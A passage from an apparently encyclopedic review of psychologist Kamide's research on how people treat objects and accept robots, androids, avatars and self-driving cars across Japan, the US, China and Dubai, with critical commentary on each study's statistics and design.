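Mori wanted roboticists to absorb Buddhist teaching so that they could control the power of their machines. Kimura questions whether Buddhism can do this in present-day Japan, where many people encounter it only at funerals. Kamide's research with Arai on what she calls human–object interaction suggests a less religious route, through the manners people practise every day with pens, glasses and computers.

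The idea came from the robot contests. Mori reported that students who took part felt they could no longer do things roughly, and had become more considerate of people and things. Kamide and Arai (2021), in *Caring for Things Helps Humans Grow*, looked for something similar in the general public. They asked 64 people, including practitioners of calligraphy, tea ceremony, flower arrangement, judo and kendo, how they treated their equipment. One flower arranger had found that people who looked after their tools improved quickly. The researchers turned the answers into 16 statements, which 687 workers rated for an object they used at work.

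The ratings formed two factors. "Care" covers behaviour such as handling the object gently and keeping it clean. "Learn" covers what people feel they gain from using it, such as self-control or kindness to others. Among another 195 workers, those who took more care of an object felt about a third of a standard deviation more connected to it.

The main survey, of 600 people, compared care and learning with 42 statements about environmentally friendly behaviour. The paper does not report effect sizes, but partial eta squared can be calculated from the sums of squares in its tables. This is roughly the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with one factor once the other factors are accounted for. For general environmental behaviour, it was 0.07 for learning and 0.01 for care. Learning had a statistically significant link with all seven kinds of behaviour, with values from about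 0.02 to 0.09. Care's largest value was 0.11, for avoiding waste. This is unsurprising, since the statements about waste include trying to repair broken things and use them for a long time, an overlap that Kamide and Arai acknowledge.

Kamide and Arai (2024), in *Human–object interaction, connectedness with nature, and life satisfaction*, followed this up with 1,102 people aged from their 20s to their 60s. Each chose an everyday possession, most often a computer or other digital device, and answered eight statements from the earlier scale. The correlations were modest:

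| | Care | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected with nature | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.004 | 0.11 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For learning and connectedness with nature this is about 11%, and for learning and life satisfaction about 1%. Care had no relation to life satisfaction, which is easy to miss in the abstract, which links life satisfaction to interactions "involving care and learning".

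The two studies also differ on whether care or learning matters more for environmental behaviour. The 2021 study concluded that learning, rather than care, seemed to promote it, but in the 2024 study care had a much stronger link. The different measures may explain this. The general measure in 2021 asked whether people tried to live in an environmentally friendly way, while the 2024 survey asked about sorting rubbish, saving water, carrying reusable bags and switching off devices. Tidy, careful people might well do these things regardless of what they have learned from their possessions.

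Neither study can establish causation. Both surveyed people once, online, and relied on self-reports. A conscientious person may clean her glasses and sort her rubbish without either habit causing the other, and some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. The 2021 paper says that care and learning "promoted" good behaviour, but also that the influence could run the other way. The 2024 paper states that it does not claim causality. It also says that all the respondents were Japanese and may have signed up because the subject interested them. A better test would randomly assign some people to look after a tool for several weeks, then compare their behaviour with that of people who had not.

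Even a positive result would support only part of Kamide's ethics, because neither survey covered robots or harm to other people. People can take good care of an object and still use it badly, as when the owner of a well-kept dagger stabs someone with it.

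## Acceptance across countries and in daily use

Kamide built her scales from Japanese people's first impressions, so her results might be a poor guide to how people respond to robots in other countries or in daily use, such as in a Japanese care home. Since 2017 she has worked on several studies that help show how widely the results apply. She led some of them and was one of many authors on others.

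### The United States, Japan and China

Kamide led the first comparison, which she and Arai published as *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (2017). They recruited 180 Americans and 180 Japanese people online and showed them photographs of a robot, along with a short story in which it had learned to communicate with humans and had picked up some human features. In the six versions of the story, the robot had two, four or six of these features, which were either all good, such as friendliness, or all bad. Thirty people in each country read each version, then rated the robot on four factors from the anshin scale.

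Americans gave the robot higher scores than Japanese respondents did for comfort, performance and controllability, but the two countries did not differ significantly on peace of mind. Oddly, Americans were clearly more comfortable with the good robot than the bad one only when the robot had six features, and Japanese respondents only when it had two. Kamide and Arai suggest that a long list of features may have confused the Japanese respondents, but this is guesswork, and 30 people per version is a small sample for such a complicated pattern.

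The main result may instead reflect a difference in how Japanese and American people use rating scales. A Japanese person who ticks 4 may feel much the same as an American who ticks 5. Kamide and Arai adjusted for how readily each person anthropomorphises things, but this would not remove such a difference. Because the anshin scale is Japanese in origin, it may also miss things that matter to Americans.

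Two years later, Arai, Kamide and colleagues (2019) reported in *Perceived ANSHIN for Anthropomorphized Robots Compared among U.S., China, and Japan* that Americans also gave higher scores than Chinese respondents. The study again had 180 Americans, 180 Japanese people and six stories, so these are probably the same respondents, with 48 Chinese people added. If the researchers divided the Chinese respondents evenly among the stories, only eight read each one.

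These results do not fit the popular picture of Japan as a nation of robot lovers. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson and the Japan scholar Cosima Wagner also dispute that picture, and Robertson attributes much of it to promotion by the state and industry. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) compared the staff of an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but on implicit measures, which infer attitudes without asking about them directly, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots.

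Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, seem to contradict Kamide and Arai. They found that making robots more humanlike, in body or mind, made Americans less comfortable but did not have this effect on Japanese people. Both results can be true, because Americans could start out more comfortable and lose some of that comfort as robots become more humanlike. However, Kamide and Arai found no overall effect of the number of human features, so their data do not show the American decline.

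### An android receptionist in Dubai and Japan

Kamide was also the lead author of *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* (2025), with seven colleagues. One was Hiroshi Ishiguro, an Osaka roboticist known for humanlike robots, or androids. The team used his android ERICA as an avatar through which a woman in another location spoke and acted. They had reasons to expect either group to be more accepting. Dubai's residents come from many countries and might welcome a new kind of colleague, but Japanese people have lived with robots for longer.

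In the first study, 120 people in each place watched two videos, each under two minutes long. ERICA worked as a receptionist in one, and the woman who operated it gave the same talk in the other. In the second study, 28 people in Dubai and 30 in Japan talked to ERICA for about ten minutes at the entrance of a research institute. The operator first told them that a human was controlling the robot. They also watched a silent video of her. Everyone rated both the avatar and the woman from 1 to 9.

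| Mean rating | Avatar, Dubai | Avatar, Japan | Woman, Dubai | Woman, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, video | 5.28 | 3.64 | 6.25 | 4.54 |
| Competence, video | 5.81 | 4.81 | 6.48 | 5.21 |
| Discomfort, video | 4.10 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Warmth, live | 5.98 | 5.78 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| Competence, live | 6.82 | 6.78 | 6.80 | 8.04 |
| Discomfort, live | 3.46 | 2.41 | 3.20 | 1.44 |

In the video study, people in Dubai found the avatar much warmer than people in Japan did, but they also found the woman warmer by almost the same amount, so the difference is weak evidence about robots. The discomfort ratings are better evidence, because the avatar made viewers in Japan more uncomfortable than the woman did, while viewers in Dubai rated the two almost the same.

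Kamide and colleagues link this to openness to other cultures, on which people in Dubai scored much higher. Across the whole sample, the correlation between openness and discomfort towards the avatar was only −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Any other difference between the two places could have produced a correlation that small.

The difference in discomfort reversed when people met the robot. Japanese visitors were less uncomfortable than visitors in Dubai, both with ERICA and with the woman. The researchers write in their discussion that visitors in the two places did not differ in how they rated the avatar. This matches their results for warmth and competence but not for discomfort.

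Recruitment may explain some of the reversal. The researchers invited passers-by in Dubai, whereas a company had recruited the Japanese participants in advance. People who sign up for an experiment may well be more at ease with an android than passers-by are. The Japanese visitors also gave the operator very high ratings, which the researchers suspect came partly from loyalty to a fellow Japanese person.

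People generally rated the woman above the avatar, even though they knew she was the one talking. The exception was the live study in Dubai, where the two tied on competence. Some visitors complained about the machine itself. They said they could not make eye contact with it, and one person in Dubai thought its makeup was too light and made it look less lively.

### What the robot does, and where

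A larger survey, *Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026), compared communities within Dubai. It covered 1,001 residents between December 2024 and February 2025. The paper's "cybernetic avatars" include on-screen characters as well as robots, and can do some things by themselves while a human operator controls the rest. Kamide was the fourth of six authors and is credited with validation and a share of the writing.

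Overall, 67.3% of respondents accepted robots in customer service and 56.9% accepted on-screen avatars. Acceptance of robots ran from 63.4% among Westerners to 74.1% among Emiratis, a gap of about 11 percentage points. The gaps between places were much larger:

| Place or task | Respondents who accepted a robot avatar |
|---|---|
| Shopping malls | 74.5% |
| Airports | 69.6% |
| Schools | 39.4% |
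| Hospitals and clinics | 37.4% |
| Nursing homes | 32.3% |
| Dental clinics | 31.6% |
| Giving information | 72.5% |
| Companionship and entertainment | 50.2% |
| Handling complaints | 43.2% |

A company could therefore better predict whether people will accept its robot from where it will work than from who will meet it. Appearance also mattered. The most popular design was humanlike in shape but obviously a robot, with 61.1% in favour, compared with 50.4% for realistic androids and 39% for animal-like robots.

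Community made more difference to some of these preferences. Emiratis were especially keen on androids, while people from the "Other Asia" group, which excludes South Asia and the Middle East, preferred cartoonish robots. The association between community and acceptance of androids was the strongest that the researchers found for any design, but it was still fairly weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1).

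They also asked people to explain their opinions of androids. One opponent compared the experience to talking with a dead person. Some supporters said androids suited Dubai's image as a city of the future, a reason that has more to do with the society than with the robot.

The overall percentages are probably a little high. Respondents were asked to imagine an ideal future Dubai, and 85% of them already had a positive view of robots. The sample was also split roughly equally among six communities. South Asians are nearly 60% of the population of the United Arab Emirates but were about a sixth of the sample, and only 48% of them accepted on-screen avatars. The figure for the whole city is therefore likely lower than 56.9%.

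### Two weeks with a robot in a care home

Nursing homes were near the bottom of that list, but some care-home residents had already tried a robot. CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project, aimed to make robots "culturally competent", or able to adapt to a person's culture. Kamide was on the project team by 2017. She was the fourteenth of 16 authors on the report of its trial, so the results reflect the project's work more than her own.

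Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, describe how residents of eight homes in England and one in Japan used Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall. It could chat, play music and games, show videos and call relatives. The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups, of which 33 people completed the trial:

- Twelve people had the full system. It knew each resident's culture from the start, so it might wave to an English resident and bring up football. If someone turned out to like sumo, it guessed that they might like other Japanese things.
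- Eleven had a more limited version, which began with generic guesses. It might bow to the same English resident and ask about Bollywood films. It also learned individual tastes, but drew no wider conclusions from them.
- Ten had their usual care and no robot.

Each robot user had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The main positive result was for emotional wellbeing, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average rose from 83.0 to 89.3 with the full system and barely changed with the limited one (74.2 to 74.9). With usual care and no robot, it fell from 82.8 to 67.6. The difference between the full system and usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019), as was the difference between having either robot and having none (p = 0.031).

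Most of that difference came from the ten people without a robot, whose scores fell by 15 points while those of the full-system group rose by six. The researchers suggest that some of the ten may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get one. They tested 12 outcomes when comparing the full system with usual care, and only this one was significant. The simplest correction for multiple tests, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, would have lowered it to about 0.004. Loneliness fell slightly among the robot users, but not significantly.

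The trial provides even less support for the cultural part of the system. After two weeks, residents rated the cultural competence of the full system at an average of 22.4 out of 28, compared with 21.3 for the limited one. Only three of the 33 residents were Japanese, far too few to compare countries. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and call for larger, longer trials.

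Of the 99 eligible residents, 45 agreed to take part and 35 started. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness, which 14 people gave. Only three objected to the idea of robots in care homes.

Kamide has worked on other robots for older people and led some of this research. According to Kyoto University, her 2019–22 grant project combined physical and mental exercise using a mobile robot and *shiritori*, a Japanese word-chain game. She has also worked with Yohei Noguchi and Fumihide Tanaka on robots that pass messages between people. The title of their 2022 paper, on which she was the second of three authors, reports that a robot seemed more serious when it shifted its weight, and that this suppressed users' anger and desire for revenge.

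### Cars and the people around them

Acceptance of a self-driving vehicle involves many people who never ride in it. Pedestrians cannot send away a self-driving bus as a resident who dislikes Pepper can send away the robot. At Nagoya, Kamide began by studying drivers, who could lose something they enjoy even if an automated car is perfectly safe. Her first grant there also covered the pleasure of driving and mind-wandering at the wheel, and KAKEN lists talks from 2016 and 2017 on measuring how much people enjoy driving.

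She then joined two projects led by Ayako Taniguchi of the University of Tsukuba. The first, from 2017 to 2020, was about how different kinds of road user communicate, and the second, from 2020 to 2025, was about public acceptance of ordinary and self-driving cars. In 2022, Kamide and Taniguchi published a book with five co-authors whose title means "The social acceptance of mobility innovation". Its subtitle, "From technology to people, from people to technology", suggests that technology and people should influence each other.

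As sole author of *The Effect of Social Cohesion on Interest, Usefulness, and Ease of Use*, Kamide (2021) studied older drivers. She examined whether social cohesion, which reflects people's intention to help each other, goes with a more favourable view of an "instructor-based" driver-assistance system among 150 older adults. She reasoned that people who help each other could also pass on information about such technology to those who are finding it harder to drive.

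This suggests that acceptance depends partly on who a person's neighbours are, which neither a better interface nor a better attitude would change. But the study could only look for associations, and sociable people may simply be more interested in new things. To test whether neighbours make the difference, a researcher could introduce the system through community groups in some districts and through car dealers in others, then compare how many people use it.

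Since 2021, Kamide has also worked with the engineers Susumu Hara and Yasue Mitsukura on the stress that noise from flying cars might cause. Papers from 2025 and 2026, on which she is the last author, compare people's reactions to real and computer-generated drones. She had made the same comparison with humanoids at Osaka, but the drone research also measures brain waves.

### Privacy and service robots

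The CARESSES researchers watched and listened to every session from nearby for safety. The residents knew this, and the researchers thought it might have inhibited some conversations. A robot that needs cameras and microphones to work raises the same problem in a home, including for visitors who never agreed to it.

In her 2022–25 privacy project, Kamide studied how people judge privacy when they deal with social and service robots. She worked on its conference papers with Arai, Masashi Kasaki, Tora Koyama and Nobuhiro Sakata. The project's keywords in KAKEN also include human dignity, anthropomorphism and the meaning of one's own existence, so she seems to have treated privacy as more than control over data. This makes sense for robots, because people may object to a machine with a face in the bedroom but not to a motion sensor, even if the sensor records more.

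The project has produced little that outsiders can assess. Its work on privacy was presented in talks to the Robotics Society of Japan in 2023 and 2024. The only journal article that KAKEN links to the grant is the 2024 survey of how people treat their possessions, which is not about privacy. None of the journal papers that Kyoto University lists for her up to October 2026 has privacy in its title.

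### The person behind the avatar

The Dubai studies were about what people think of an avatar when they meet one, whereas Kamide's work with the psychiatrist Hirokazu Kumazaki of Nagasaki University is more about the person operating it. In *Social Role–Based Training Using a Computer Graphics Avatar* (2026), Kumazaki, Kamide and colleagues tested whether autistic adults could gain confidence in guiding and helping strangers by doing it through a cartoon character on a screen. Kamide was the second of six authors, and Ishiguro was the last.

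The screen stood in a busy commercial facility, while the operators sat in a rehabilitation centre they already knew. They could see the people they were helping without being seen. At first they only pressed buttons to make the avatar speak. Once they were used to that, they talked through a microphone, and software changed their voice to suit the character. Another participant sat beside each operator to observe, and a trainer gave encouragement and feedback.

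Twenty people had this training once a week for five weeks, along with ordinary communication lessons. Another 18 had only the lessons, and nobody in either group dropped out. To test whether the benefits lasted without the avatar, the researchers had everyone guide and help strangers face to face in a community café. Two weeks after the last session, the avatar group had gained more self-efficacy, or belief in their ability to do this, as rated by themselves (p = 0.008) and by observers (p < 0.001). Observers also reported a larger fall in anxiety and a larger rise in self-confidence in the avatar group.

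The café test is a strength, since people often learn a skill in training and then fail to use it elsewhere. The comparison between the groups is much weaker. The researchers assigned people by order of enrolment instead of at random, and the observers knew who had used the avatar. The avatar group also had about two hours of training a week and the other group only one, so the extra hour could explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would give the other group an extra hour of practice without an avatar.

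Kamide's other recent papers with Ishiguro's and Kumazaki's groups include a 2025 field trial of avatar robots in classrooms and a January 2026 study of whether dialysis patients under psychological stress accept communication robots. She was a middle author on the classroom paper and second author on the dialysis paper.

Kyoto University lists five research grants involving her that were running in October 2026:

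| Period | Leader | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–29 | Kamide | human–robot coexistence and cultural diversity |
| 2026–29 | Hiroshi Ishiguro | conversational robots that form social relationships and emulate personalities |
| 2025–29 | Hirokazu Kumazaki | group conversation software to deepen self-awareness in people with developmental disorders |
| 2024–28 | Yuichiro Yoshikawa | avatar spaces that support introspection |
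| 2023–28 | Fumihide Tanaka | robots and other physical agents to reduce isolation among older people |

Kamide's grant is for a model of how people and robots can live together that takes cultural diversity into account, and its keywords include acceptability and cultural comparison. To separate the effects of culture and setting, she would need to study the same robot doing the same job in several countries, long enough for its novelty to wear off.
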